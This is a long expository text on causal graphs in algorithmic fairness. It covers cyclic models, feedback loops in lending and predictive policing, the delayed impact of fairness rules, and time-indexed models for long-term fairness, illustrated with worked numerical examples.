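Bongers and colleagues prove that every acyclic model has a unique solution. An analyst finds it by substituting the equations into one another, with causes before effects. A counterfactual for a rejected applicant relies on this order. The analyst changes A, then recomputes creditworthiness, the record and the decision in that order, so each equation uses only values that are already available.

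A loop can allow a variable to have more than one possible value, even when the applicant's unobserved factors are known. In one of Bongers and colleagues' examples, x₁ = x₂ − x₂² + e² and x₂ = x₁. These equations imply that x₁² = e², so x₁ can be either e or −e. If x₁ were an applicant's credit score relative to the average and e were 30, the score could be 30 points above average or 30 points below. A lender might approve the applicant with the higher score and reject them with the lower one, so we could not tell from the model whether the applicant had grounds for complaint.

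Even a well-behaved loop complicates the direct effect of group membership. Suppose the lender in the linear loop above also deducts $2,000 from each loan to group 1. With the credit record held fixed, the direct effect is −$2,000. But abolishing the deduction would raise the average loan in group 1 by about $2,670, because larger loans would improve people's records, which would increase their loans further. In an acyclic linear model, where the loan does not affect the record, both amounts would be $2,000. With the loop, a court awarding damages would have to decide which figure measures the harm.

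#### Interventions that leave a working model

Setting a variable only deletes arrows, so it cannot create a loop, and an acyclic model still has one solution afterwards. Cyclic models offer no such guarantee. Bongers and colleagues give an example with three variables, which could stand for a loan L, a credit record R and an adjustment P that the bureau makes for debt:

L = R + e₁,  R = L + P + e₂,  P = −L + e₃

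The adjustment cancels the effect of the loan on the record, so R = e₂ + e₃, which determines the other variables. If a regulator orders the bureau to use the same adjustment, P = 1, for everyone, the remaining equations require e₁ + e₂ = −1, which is false for almost everybody. The model therefore gives no prediction for the reform, even though it could describe the existing system.

A loop can also make an intervention ambiguous. In Mooij's example, a bath has its tap running and its drain open, and the water has settled at a constant depth. Someone could keep the water deeper by narrowing the drain, and the outflow would settle back to the rate at which the tap supplies water. They could also keep it deeper by pouring in extra water, which would increase the outflow. Both interventions set the depth to the same value, so "set the depth" does not determine the outflow. In a causal Bayesian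 network, each variable has only one mechanism to replace, so the instruction has a single meaning.

This ambiguity could affect an auditor's estimate of what would happen if group 1 had the same average credit record as group 0. If records and loans have reached an equilibrium, correcting the bureau's errors and granting more loans might both produce that average but affect later borrowing differently.

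#### Leaving variables out

No dataset contains every step between group membership and a loan. In an acyclic model, an analyst can remove a variable by substituting its equation wherever it appears. For example, suppose A is group membership, W is creditworthiness and X is the record, with W = −10A + U_W and X = W + U_X. Substituting for W gives X = −10A + U_W + U_X, which gives the same answer to any question about A and X. An auditor can therefore estimate the total effect of group membership on the record without measuring creditworthiness.

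The simple factorisation can fail even without loops if the graph omits a common cause, such as a local recession that harms both credit records and repayment.

If a graph contains loops, an analyst may be unable to remove a variable from the model. Bongers and colleagues describe a model in which x₂ can be either x₁ or −x₁, and x₃ copies x₂. Without x₂, x₃ would have to be a function of x₁ that takes two values at once, which is impossible. They prove that an analyst can safely remove a set of variables if the equations for that set have a unique solution for every value of the variables that feed into it. Acyclic models always meet this condition.

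#### Independence rules

The back-door adjustment works because blocking a path in the graph guarantees independence in the data. This guarantee can fail in a loop, though it still holds for linear loops under mild conditions. For variables with finitely many values, Bongers and colleagues report that it holds if each part of the model that contains all its own causes has a unique solution. *Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem* (2025) points out that a unique solution for the model as a whole is not enough.

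When the guarantee fails, an auditor could adjust for the variables indicated by the graph and still find an association between group membership and the decision. The auditor might then blame a lender who had treated applicants with the same record alike.

### Causes come before effects

One argument for banning loops is that if causes precede their effects, a chain of causes cannot return to an earlier event. For example, a loan in March can affect a credit record in April, and that record can affect a loan in May, but the May loan cannot affect the March one.

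The argument is convincing for events, but the nodes of a graph are variables, and a variable such as "income" or "credit record" often covers a long period. Suppose the lender reviews each loan monthly, and the record in month t depends on the loan in the month before:

X_t = −4A + 0.5D_(t−1) + U_X,t

D_t = 0.5X_t + U_D,t

With a separate node for each month, this is a DAG. Now suppose the analyst has only yearly averages, which we can write as X̄ and D̄. Averaging the equations over twelve months gives

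X̄ = −4A + 0.5D̄ + Ū_X + 0.5(D₀ − D₁₂)/12

D̄ = 0.5X̄ + Ū_D

where D₀ is the loan in the month before the year began and D₁₂ is the loan in its last month. The final term in the first equation is small. If the loan grows by $2,400 over the year, the term changes the average record by only a tenth of a point. Without it, these are the equations of the linear loop above. Each yearly average appears in the equation for the other, although no event affected its own past.

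Mooij makes a similar point about variables that respond to one another so quickly that the cycle is effectively "instantaneous", such as price, supply and demand. Whether a loop appears therefore depends on both the process and how often someone measures it.

An analyst who has only yearly averages and insists on a DAG must leave out one of the two arrows, which can lead to a false finding of bias. With this same loop, a search restricted to DAGs made a lender who ignored group membership appear to favour group 1 by $1,600. The time argument implies that a DAG exists at some level of detail, but the data may not be that detailed.

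Gorbach, de Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks*, suggest two ways to keep using a DAG. One is to use a separate variable for each date, which they say frequently avoids loops that arise over time. The other is to merge the variables in the loop into a single node. In their example, two background variables each depend on the other with a coefficient of 0.1, and both affect a treatment and its outcome. Their mutual influence doesn't matter for the effect of the treatment, so an analyst can draw them as one node and adjust for both.

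Merging could work in lending if, for example, an applicant's health and income affected each other and both influenced the loan and its repayment. It would not work for the loop between loans and records, because a single node for both would hide whether a gap between groups began with the lender's rule or with the bureau's, which someone claiming discrimination has to establish. Gorbach and colleagues themselves warn that merging may not help when the loop is relevant to the effect.

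### What fairness research assumes

Tang and colleagues knew of no cyclic models in the fairness literature in 2023. They restricted their survey to acyclic models partly to match that literature and partly because cyclic models bring technical complications. The first reason explains why a survey would follow the convention, but not why the field adopted it. The technical reason is stronger because many steps in measuring discrimination rely on acyclicity. However, Tang and colleagues acknowledge that acyclic models cannot represent the equilibrium of a process with causal cycles.

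Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly follows the same convention. Alvarez and Ruggieri call acyclicity a common assumption in causal fairness research. *CausalPre* (2025), which presents a method for making training data fairer before a model is trained, starts from a graph with no directed cycles and uses the standard factorisation. Chikahara's method for handling several possible graphs and the 2026 study of borrowers' effort also exclude loops. Fairness measures defined on cyclic models appear to be rare, if they exist at all.

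Fairness researchers are aware of feedback. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* lists feedback loops among the structural problems the field must confront. But the mathematics of cyclic models is less developed, especially for counterfactuals. Saha and Rathore (2025), in *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions*, note that most counterfactual methods assume a DAG and that many properties of acyclic models no longer hold once there is feedback. They develop a theory of counterfactuals for cyclic models under interventions that shift or rescale a variable's mechanism, such as a lender's decision to add a fixed bonus to one group's loans.

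## What does a one-period graph miss when outcomes become later data?

A default this year can leave a borrower less able to repay a loan next year. Lam represents this by adding an arrow from the outcome Y to creditworthiness W. The arrow creates a short loop (W → Y → W) and a longer one through the credit record X and the lender's decision D (W → X → D → Y → W). Lam acknowledges that this breaks the rule against loops, but argues that analysts still need to model how fairness policies may perpetuate disparities over time.

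A one-period graph has a single node for each variable and leaves out the arrow from lending decisions to applicants' later creditworthiness. It can still describe one round of lending accurately. By the next round, however, the first round's decisions have affected applicants' creditworthiness, and an analyst who draws a new graph for that round can't separate those effects from everything else that affects creditworthiness.

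### A second year of lending

In the earlier lending example, members of group 1 borrowed $9,000 less on average: $2,000 because of the lender's use of group membership, $2,000 because of the credit bureau's bias and $5,000 because they were 10 points less creditworthy. Now let the loan affect what happens next:

Y = 0.1W + 0.2D

next year's W = 0.6W + Y − 3A

Y measures the borrower's financial outcome on the same point scale as creditworthiness. Borrowers do better if they started out more creditworthy or got a larger loan. The −3A term stands for everything else that holds group 1 back during the year, such as lower wages.

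For group 1, Y is 0.1 × (−10) + 0.2 × (−9), or −2.8. The gap in creditworthiness the next year is −6 − 2.8 − 3, or −11.8 points. If the lender and the bureau behave as before, the gap in credit records is −15.8 points and the gap in loans is 0.5 × (−15.8) − 2 = −9.9, or $9,900.

Suppose someone considers the lender's use of group membership and the bureau's bias unfair, but not the gap in creditworthiness. To find how much of the $9,900 comes from the first year's unfair treatment, we can rerun that year without it. The first loan gap would have been $5,000, Y would have been −2, and the next year's gap in creditworthiness would have been 11 points. The unfair treatment therefore lowered group 1's creditworthiness by another 0.8 points, which makes the second loan $400 smaller.

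| Source of the second year's loan gap | New one-period graph | Calculation over both years |
|---|---|---|
| The lender's use of A this year | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| The biased record this year | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Unfair treatment last year | not shown | $400 |
| Creditworthiness, apart from last year's unfair treatment | $5,900 (includes the $400) | $5,500 |
| Total | $9,900 | $9,900 |

With the new one-period graph, the analyst would report $4,000 of discrimination instead of $4,400. The error matters more if the lender reforms. Suppose that in the second year the lender stops penalising group 1 and corrects for the bureau's bias by using the rule D = 0.5X + 2A. The analyst would then find no unfair effect, although members of group 1 would still borrow $400 less because of how the lender and the bureau treated them the year before.

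Every number in the middle column is accurate for the second year, but the analyst can't tell from them where the gap in creditworthiness came from. The 10-point gap in the first year could also include the effects of earlier loan decisions.

If the lender had used the counterfactually fair rule D = 0.5X + 7A to give both groups the same average loan in the first year, group 1 would still have been 10 points less creditworthy in the second year.

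### What the decision changes

The first year's treatment made the second loan an extra $400 smaller by reducing the borrowers' actual ability to repay. If it had instead taken 0.8 points off their credit records without affecting that ability, the second loan would still have been $400 smaller, but the analyst would have attributed the difference to biased measurement.

In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) reviewed 24 papers on feedback in automated decisions and sorted the loops into five kinds by what the decision changes. They note that all five can occur in lending.

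| What the decision changes | Example in lending | Kind of bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| The person's circumstances | A loan makes someone more or less able to repay the next one | Historical: the data are accurate, but past treatment produced the inequality |
| The recorded features | A credit score rises after repayment and falls after default | Measurement: the record misstates what it is meant to measure |
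| Who is sampled | Members of a group that lenders often refuse stop applying | Representation: the data leave some people out |
| Which outcomes are seen, and so the model after retraining | The lender learns about repayment only from borrowers | Representation |
| The outcome | A higher interest rate makes default more likely | Measurement |

Lam's added arrow, Y → W, belongs in the first row, and Lam's block diagram, in which outcomes are recorded as future data, belongs in the second. Lam treats the two as one loop, but they need different remedies. A bureau can correct a misleading record, while a person whose finances have suffered needs money or time.

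Lam's one-period graph already includes the arrow in the last row, D → Y. Pagan and colleagues count it as part of a loop only if someone reuses the outcome, for example to retrain the model.

Changes in who applies are especially easy to miss, because a graph that covers only applicants has no node for the decision to apply. Suppose 100 members of group 1 apply for loans and the lender approves 40, compared with 60 out of 100 in group 0. The next year, the 50 people in group 1 with the weakest records decide not to apply. The lender approves the same 40 people, so group 1's approval rate rises to 80%. Someone who looks only at that year's applicants might conclude that the lender favours group 1, though no more of the group's members have loans than before.

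People may also change their records on purpose. Pagan and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who opens several lines of credit to improve their record without becoming better able to repay. Similarly, a student can train for an admissions test without learning more of what the college wants. If only one group can afford the training, the test becomes a worse measure of the other group's preparation.

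Feedback can make bias worse or reduce it. Pagan and colleagues simulated a website that recommends an item to 1,000 users in two groups. In one version, users left if they received no recommendation, and their replacements were more likely to come from whichever group was larger. The group less interested in the item shrank from 504 users to 89. In another version, the system at first underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the users' later clicks almost eliminated this error. Because Pagan and colleagues chose the simulation's rules, these results show what each kind of loop can do, not how often it happens.

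#### Predictions that come true

Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, reviewed 84 works on predictions that influence what they predict. They adopt Pagan and colleagues' classification of loops and add a distinction between self-fulfilling and self-negating ones. A loop is self-fulfilling if, for example, doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because a model predicts that a patient will die, since the prediction may then cause the death. It is self-negating if a hospital gives extra care to patients whom a model expects to return, because some of them will then stay well and the model will appear to have been wrong.

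A self-fulfilling loop can hide unfairness from a statistical test. Suppose 10% of the borrowers in each group would default at the ordinary interest rate. A lender wrongly expects 20% of group 1 to default and charges them a higher rate, and the higher payments raise their default rate to 20%. The forecast then passes a calibration test, because 20% of group 1 do default. A model retrained on these loans would predict more defaults in group 1.

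Fybish and Susnjak also distinguish two ways in which data can shift. In a covariate shift, the mix of people changes, but people with the same features have the same outcomes as before. This might happen when some applicants stay away. In a concept shift, the relationship between features and outcomes changes. The higher interest rate causes a concept shift, because a credit record that used to mean a 10% risk of default now means a 20% risk. A lender relying on last year's estimates of repayment would then misjudge even applicants whose records look the same as last year's.

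### When a fairness rule lowers credit scores

The second-year calculation assumed that larger loans help people. If they hurt instead, so that Y = 0.1W − 0.2D, the unfair treatment in the first year would have raised group 1's creditworthiness by 0.8 points by keeping them out of some harmful debt. In practice, the same loan can help one borrower and harm another. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), Liu, Dean and colleagues worked out what this means for lenders who adopt a fairness rule.

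In their model, everyone has a credit score x and a probability ρ(x) of repaying a loan. A borrower's score rises by c₊ after repayment and changes by c₋, a negative number, after default, so the expected change is

Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x))

The bank's expected profit has the same form, but uses the bank's gain from repayment and loss from default. People who receive no loan keep the same score. The average change in a group's score is then the sum, over all scores x, of the product of the share of the group with score x, the share of those people who get loans, and Δ(x).

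Liu and colleagues compare three lending rules. The bank maximises profit under all three, and the first requires nothing else. Demographic parity also requires it to lend to the same share of each group. Equal opportunity instead requires it to lend to the same share of the people in each group who would repay.

In their simulations, a borrower's score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after default, so a loan raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what it earns from a repaid loan, the bank makes a profit only when that chance is above 80%. A bank that maximises profit therefore refuses some people whose expected scores a loan would raise.

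In an invented distribution of scores for a small disadvantaged group, a fifth of the members have a 90% chance of repaying, another fifth have a 70% chance, and the rest have a 50% chance. A loan changes their scores by an average of +52.5, +7.5 and −37.5 points, respectively. The bank lends to the people with the highest scores first.

| Share of the group that gets loans | Average change in the group's score | Compared with profit maximisation |
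|---|---|---|
| 20% (maximum profit) | +10.5 | — |
| 40% | +12.0 | better |
| 44% | +10.5 | the same |
| 72% | 0 | worse; scores stagnate |
| 80% | −3.0 | worse; scores fall |

A fairness rule that raises lending to between 20% and 44% helps the group more than profit maximisation does. Beyond 44% it helps less, and beyond 72% the group would have been better off with no loans. Liu and colleagues call this active harm, and they prove that profit maximisation never causes it as long as the bank is more cautious than the borrowers' own interests require.

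Demographic parity can make a bank lend too much to a disadvantaged group when that group is small. If the bank would otherwise lend to 80% of a much larger group, it loses more by refusing profitable customers in that group than by making bad loans in the small one. It therefore meets the requirement mostly by raising the small group's lending rate to almost 80%.

Equal opportunity can also lead to too much or too little lending. If the disadvantaged group is very unequal internally, almost everyone in it who would repay may already have a high score and a loan. The bank might then be lending to a larger share of reliable borrowers in that group than in the other, even though it lends to fewer people there overall. Equalising the shares would reduce the group's access to loans. Liu and colleagues found that either fairness rule can harm the group in cases where the other helps it.

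They also applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, comparing black borrowers with non-Hispanic white borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times what it earned from a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered black borrowers' average score. Equal opportunity and profit maximisation changed that average by similar amounts, and neither lowered it. When a default cost ten times what the bank earned from a repaid loan, none of the three rules lowered the average.

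The scores and repayment rates are real, but the 75-point gain and the 150-point loss are assumptions, so the simulation shows only that demographic parity could harm black borrowers. Liu and colleagues also model only one step and leave the scores of refused applicants unchanged. Creager and colleagues point out that a refusal could itself cause financial trouble. If refusals lowered scores, lending to more applicants would look better.

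Biased records also strengthen the case for a fairness rule. If the bank underestimates the scores of a disadvantaged group, as it does when a credit bureau takes 4 points off the scores of group 1, it lends to too few of the group's members under all three rules. This leaves more room for extra lending to help.

A one-period analysis of the loan decision would miss the harm because the borrower's later score is not in the graph. A bank could lend to both groups at the same rate, with group membership having no effect on its decisions, and still leave one group with worse credit. Liu and colleagues say their approach avoids the delicate task of modelling how a protected attribute affects everything else, and models only how decisions lead to outcomes. This helps in choosing a lending policy, but the approach cannot show whether an existing gap came from discrimination.

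Liu and colleagues suggest that a bank that can predict these changes in score well should directly maximize the improvement in the disadvantaged group's average score, subject to a limit on lost profit. In the example, it would lend to 40% of the group. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) applies a similar idea to model training, where the model must be as accurate as possible while keeping its delayed effects on people within set limits.

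### Repayment that nobody sees

To choose the 40% rate, the bank would have to know that some applicants have a 70% chance of repaying, but under profit maximisation it has never lent to them. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues called this the selective labels problem in a 2017 paper. A label is the recorded outcome a model learns from, and the lender gets labels only for the people it lends to. Pagan and colleagues give similar examples from hiring, where an employer learns how well people work only if it hires them, and from policing, where officers record crime only in the places they patrol.

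The lender's underestimates of applicants can last longer than its overestimates. Suppose it lends only to people it thinks have at least an 80% chance of repaying. If it expects 85% of a certain kind of applicant to repay and only 60% do, it will lose money and soon revise its estimate. If it expects 60% to repay when 85% would, it will refuse all of them and never find out. A group that lenders mostly refused in the past is especially exposed to this second mistake, because lenders have the least evidence about it.

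Retraining the model on newer loans does not solve this problem, because those loans also went only to people the model approved. The new data may even look complete, because it has a repayment outcome for every borrower.

Looking only at borrowers can also distort comparisons between groups. If the lender uses both group membership (A) and the credit record (X), the decision (D) is a collider, A → D ← X, and looking only at approved applicants conditions on it. If two groups have identical records but the lender requires a score of 600 from group 0 and 640 from group 1, the borrowers in group 1 will have higher scores on average and will probably repay more often. Group 1 would then look safer from the loan book alone, although the only difference is that the lender required higher scores from it.

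A lender can collect the missing repayment data by randomly approving some applicants it would normally refuse. This costs money, and some of those borrowers will default and damage their credit. In Liu and colleagues' model, loans are most likely to harm people with the lowest scores, which suggests limiting the experiment to people just below the current threshold.

### Patrols that produce their own evidence

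In policing, a feedback loop can occur even if nobody's behaviour changes. Recorded crime determines where officers go, officers discover more offences where they go, and those offences are added to the record. In the lending graph's terms, the decision changes the data X without necessarily changing what X is meant to measure.

Enforcement decisions can change crime records dramatically. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, reports that after New York police changed their strategy on public marijuana possession, arrests rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, with the largest share in mostly black and Latino neighbourhoods. This is strong evidence that decisions affect the data, which is one half of the loop, but it does not show that the new arrests then led police to send more officers to the same places.

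#### The Oakland simulation

Isaac, who later worked with Chiappa on fairness, had investigated the whole loop with the statistician Kristian Lum in 2016. They used an algorithm published by the developers of PredPol, a commercial program that forecasts where crime will occur. It divides a city into small boxes and predicts the rate of crime in each:

rate at time t = μ + sum over past crimes i of θω · e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

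Here μ is the box's background rate, tᵢ is the time of a past crime there, θ determines how much each crime raises the forecast, and ω determines how fast the increase fades. The model came from research on earthquake aftershocks. It uses only the type, place and time of crimes, and the company argued that leaving out race eliminated the possibility of civil rights violations, according to The Markup (2021). Leaving out race in this way is called fairness through unawareness, and it fails if the crime records are biased.

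Lum and Isaac gave a predictive policing algorithm police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. For comparison, they used a national health survey and a synthetic population of the city to estimate where drug users lived. The algorithm would have disproportionately sent police to black and Latino neighbourhoods. When they assumed officers would find additional crime in the targeted places, the algorithm recommended those places more and more.

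The first result depends on how well the survey shows where drug crimes happen. People may buy or use drugs away from home. However, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where Lum worked, notes in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to occur near home. The second result does not depend on the survey. The group explains that the algorithm would make the records unrepresentative even if they were representative at first. But the simulation assumed that officers would find the extra crime, and no police force in the study followed the forecasts.

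#### Why small differences run away

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model the feedback loop with an urn of coloured balls. A city has one officer and two neighbourhoods, each represented by a colour. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the neighbourhood of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. The share of each colour is therefore both the current estimate of where crime happens and the chance of a visit.

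If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the shares settle at random values whose distribution depends on the balls in the urn at the start. With one ball of each colour, any final division is equally likely, so the officer could end up spending 90% of the time in one neighbourhood.

If the crime rates differ, the result is more extreme. Let p be neighbourhood A's current share of the balls, and let λ_A and λ_B be the chances that a visit to each neighbourhood uncovers a crime. A's share of new balls is

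pλ_A / (pλ_A + (1 − p)λ_B)

Suppose these chances are 10% in A and 11% in B. When the urn has equal numbers of each colour, about 48% of new balls are for A, which correctly reflects the ratio of 10 to 11. But once A's share of the urn has fallen to 30%, only 28% of new balls are for A, because the officer visits it less often. Ensign and colleagues prove that A's share eventually falls to zero, so all patrols go to B.

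Ensign and colleagues tested their urn model on two Oakland neighbourhoods with 609 and 379 recorded incidents. Estimated drug use implied that 56.7% of patrols should go to the first, but the model assigned all of them there. Residents' reports of crime can limit this runaway feedback because they don't depend on where officers are. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight and reports reflect the true crime rates, the researchers' formula gives the first neighbourhood about 60% of patrols, which is still too many but much closer to 56.7%.

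However, reported crime may also respond to policing. Isaac cites research showing that a 10% increase in officers per resident is associated with a 1.5% increase in the reporting rate for household thefts. In Milwaukee, residents of minority neighbourhoods made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat a man named Frank Jude. An algorithm that uses only reported crime might therefore send too few officers to places where people have stopped trusting the police.

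Ensign and colleagues also propose filtering the data that the forecasting program receives, without changing the program. If 90% of patrols go to neighbourhood A and 10% to B, the police discard 90% of the incidents that officers discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. When crime rates are equal, A and B then contribute equally to the retained incidents, because 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. In general, the retained incidents are proportional to the true crime rates. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, the corrected forecasts fluctuated around the right division of patrols.

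The correction removes the bias that comes from where officers go, but it works only if they discover crime in each neighbourhood in proportion to how much occurs there. If they arrest people for marijuana in one neighbourhood and ignore it in another, the algorithm will still learn the difference in arrests. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may fail when discovered and reported crimes do not track true crime rates.

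#### A field trial in Los Angeles

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used data from real patrols. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department received daily maps with 20 target areas, each 500 by 500 feet. An algorithm selected the areas on randomly chosen days, and a police analyst selected them on the other days. The officers did not know whether a map came from the algorithm or the analyst. Brantingham and Mohler had helped develop the algorithm, which Lum and Isaac later used in their simulation.

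The racial shares of arrests in the three divisions did not differ significantly between analyst days and algorithm days (p = 0.70). In the Southwest division, black people accounted for 66% of arrests on analyst days and 67% on algorithm days. The total number of arrests did not rise significantly in any division.

Inside the target areas, arrests were roughly 70% to 100% higher on algorithm days than on analyst days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm choosing places with more crime, since arrests per reported crime did not rise significantly in any division and fell in one. The racial shares of arrests inside the target areas did not differ significantly either (p = 0.40). In Southwest, black people made up 71 of 102 arrests (70%) on analyst days and 158 of 208 (76%) on algorithm days. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial was too small to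 rule out a real one.

This is good evidence that replacing the analysts' maps with the algorithm's did not cause a large immediate change in who was arrested. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show the arrests were fair, because the same bias could be present with either set of maps. The algorithm also relied on reported burglaries and car thefts rather than drug arrests, so officers could not strengthen a forecast just by making more arrests. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if a program uses arrests or crimes that police have discretion over.

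The design also made a slow loop hard to detect. The two kinds of map alternated within each division, so crimes reported on both kinds of day entered the same history, which the algorithm used for its next forecasts. If the algorithm's patrols gradually distorted that history, the distortion would have affected later days of both kinds, and comparing them would have cancelled much of it out. To measure the loop, researchers would have to assign whole areas to one method for months or years and keep each area's records separate. The Markup reported in 2021 that few independent empirical reviews of predictive policing software had been done, because the companies had not released their raw data.

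## Does dating each variable remove the loop?

Lam's arrow from the outcome Y to creditworthiness W closes a loop because the graph has only one node for creditworthiness. In a time-indexed graph, each variable has a separate node for each date, so the arrow runs from this year's outcome to next year's creditworthiness and no directed path leads back. The claim that DAGs cannot model feedback therefore holds only for one-period graphs. A time-indexed graph requires more data and stronger assumptions.

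### Three years of lending

A diagram of the lending example over three years has the protected attribute A on the left and three columns to its right, one for each year. Each column contains creditworthiness W, the credit record X, the loan D and the outcome Y, joined by the arrows W → X → D → Y and W → Y. A has arrows to W, X and D in every column. Between columns, one arrow runs from W to the next year's W, because creditworthiness persists, and another runs from Y to the next year's W.

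This graph has 13 nodes and 25 arrows. Arrows within a year always follow the order W, X, D, Y, and all arrows between years point forward, so there can be no loop. The usual factorisation applies:

p(a) · product over t of p(w_t | w_(t−1), y_(t−1), a) · p(x_t | w_t, a) · p(d_t | x_t, a) · p(y_t | w_t, d_t)

where the first year's W depends only on A.

An analyst can now ask questions that a one-period graph cannot express, such as how delaying a reform affects later loans. With the earlier equations, the gap in creditworthiness is 10 points in the first year, 11.8 in the second and 13.24 in the third. If the lender waits until the third year to stop penalising group 1 and to correct for the credit bureau's bias, members of group 1 borrow $6,620 less than others on average that year. If the lender had reformed in the first year, the third-year gap would have been 11.8 points in creditworthiness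 and $5,900 in loans. The delay therefore widens the third-year loan gap by $720, even though the lender's rule that year is the same in both cases.

### A general model of repeated decisions

Creager and colleagues proposed in 2020 that DAGs of this kind could unify research on fairness over time, which until then had used a different model for each application. Their general model has four equations. With D for the decision, they are

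A = f_A(U_A)

X₀ = f₀(A, U₀)

D_t = f_D(X_t, A, U_D,t)

X_(t+1) = f_X(X_t, D_t, A, U_X,t+1)

Apart from the protected attribute A, this is a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choice in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. A stays the same and can affect every step.

Even a rule that ignores A can widen the gap in scores between groups in this model. Suppose a lender approves everyone above a certain score, a loan raises a person's score, and a refusal lowers it. If one group starts with higher scores, more of its members get loans and see their scores keep rising, while more members of the other group are refused and see their scores keep falling.

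Creager and colleagues also redrew several published models as DAGs, including the one in which Liu and colleagues found that a fairness rule could lower a disadvantaged group's credit scores. In the redrawn graph, group membership affects the score, and both affect the lender's decision and whether the person would repay a loan. The score, the decision and repayment then determine the new score. To extend the model from one step to many, the analyst uses the new score as the starting point for the next round. Drawing the graph also revealed that repayment depends only on the score in the original paper's analysis, but on both the score and the group in its code.

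Another advantage is that other organisations' decisions can have their own nodes. In one simulation, the credit bureau raised every score below 600 to 600. When the bank's threshold for a low-scoring group was below 600, this made the group's average later score worse, because the bank lent to people whose raised scores qualified them for loans they were unlikely to repay.

#### Estimating the effects of an untried rule

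Liu and colleagues assumed that the bank knows how likely each applicant is to repay. A real bank has to estimate this from loans made under its old rule. Creager and colleagues compared two ways of doing so in simulated data, where the old rule approved applicants with scores above 620. They wanted to predict the bank's profit and the change in each group's scores under other thresholds.

The first method was a regression, fitted to past borrowers, that predicts profit from an applicant's score and group. It did badly at low thresholds because few people with low scores had received loans. The second was a doubly robust estimator, which also uses the probability that the old rule would have approved each person. Suppose the old rule approved 100 of 1,000 low-scoring applicants at random. A regression fitted mostly to high scorers predicts a profit of $200 on each loan to a low scorer, but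 the bank lost an average of $1,000 on those 100 loans. The estimator counts each of the 100 borrowers as ten applicants, so it corrects the prediction by the average error of −$1,200 and gives a loss of $1,000 per loan.

The doubly robust estimator had lower error for both groups at every threshold. It also led to better lending rules when the bank wanted to balance profit against equal opportunity. Creager and colleagues used the graph to choose the adjustment variables, since the score and group block every back-door path in it from the decision to profit.

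However, the comparison depends on some lending decisions being random, which may not be the case in real loan data. Creager and colleagues reversed 10% of the simulated bank's decisions at random, because a strict cutoff would have left no borrowers below 620 to learn from. The graph shows which variables to adjust for, but it cannot supply the missing data on loans that were never made.

#### Errors that profits do not reveal

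Small errors can grow as a model runs forward. Creager and colleagues tested this by simulating an equal opportunity policy over many steps with two kinds of error. In the first, the bank set its thresholds using repayment rates averaged over both groups instead of each group's own. In the second, the simulation also used those averaged rates to determine who repaid.

Neither error changed the bank's expected profit much, but both had a larger effect on the predicted changes in each group's credit scores, especially the second error. A bank that checks its model against its profits could therefore conclude that the model works well even when its forecasts for a disadvantaged group are badly wrong.

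### Fairness within a year and across years

A time-indexed graph lets an analyst separate unfair treatment today from the effects of the past. *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (Hu and Zhang, 2022) defines the two as different sets of paths. Short-term unfairness is the effect of the protected attribute A on a decision within one period, along the direct arrow from A to that decision and through any features the lender cannot justify using. Long-term unfairness is A's effect on a decision at a chosen future date, along paths through people's earlier features and the decisions based on them. The analyst can exclude features that are legitimate grounds for a decision and that past decisions did not alter.

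Hu and Zhang's training method accounts for how a new model changes the data it will later receive. It starts with a model trained on historical data, simulates the population its decisions would produce, and retrains the model on that population. It repeats the simulation and retraining until the model stops changing. Each round minimises a weighted sum of prediction error, long-term unfairness and short-term unfairness. Hu and Zhang prove that the process converges if decisions affect people's features weakly enough, but this condition becomes harder to meet as the time horizon gets longer.

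The method was tested on 5,000 simulated loan applicants over five rounds. The table gives accuracy and the two measures of unfairness, for which zero is perfectly fair.

| Model | Accuracy, round 5 | Short-term unfairness, round 5 | Long-term unfairness, round 1 | Long-term unfairness, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 0.917 | 0.174 | 0.058 | 0.340 |
| Demographic parity | 0.725 | 0.232 | 0.180 | 0.481 |
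| Equal opportunity | 0.814 | 0.020 | 0.080 | 0.352 |
| Hu and Zhang's method | 0.692 | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.002 |

The model trained for demographic parity was less fair on both measures than the model with no fairness rule. The new method almost eliminated both kinds of unfairness but had the lowest accuracy. A second test started from the records of 3,000 Taiwanese credit-card customers and simulated what happened next. In the fourth round, the new method reduced long-term unfairness from 0.433 to 0.003, while accuracy fell from 82% to 69%.

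These results show that the method can work when its assumptions hold. Hu and Zhang gave it the true rule for how decisions change people's finances, and they acknowledge that a graph learned from data could introduce further errors. In the simulation, one group's finances improve by 1.0 every round and the other's by 0.2, whatever the bank decides. Some of the growing gap in the table therefore comes from outside the bank, as the −3A term does in the lending example.

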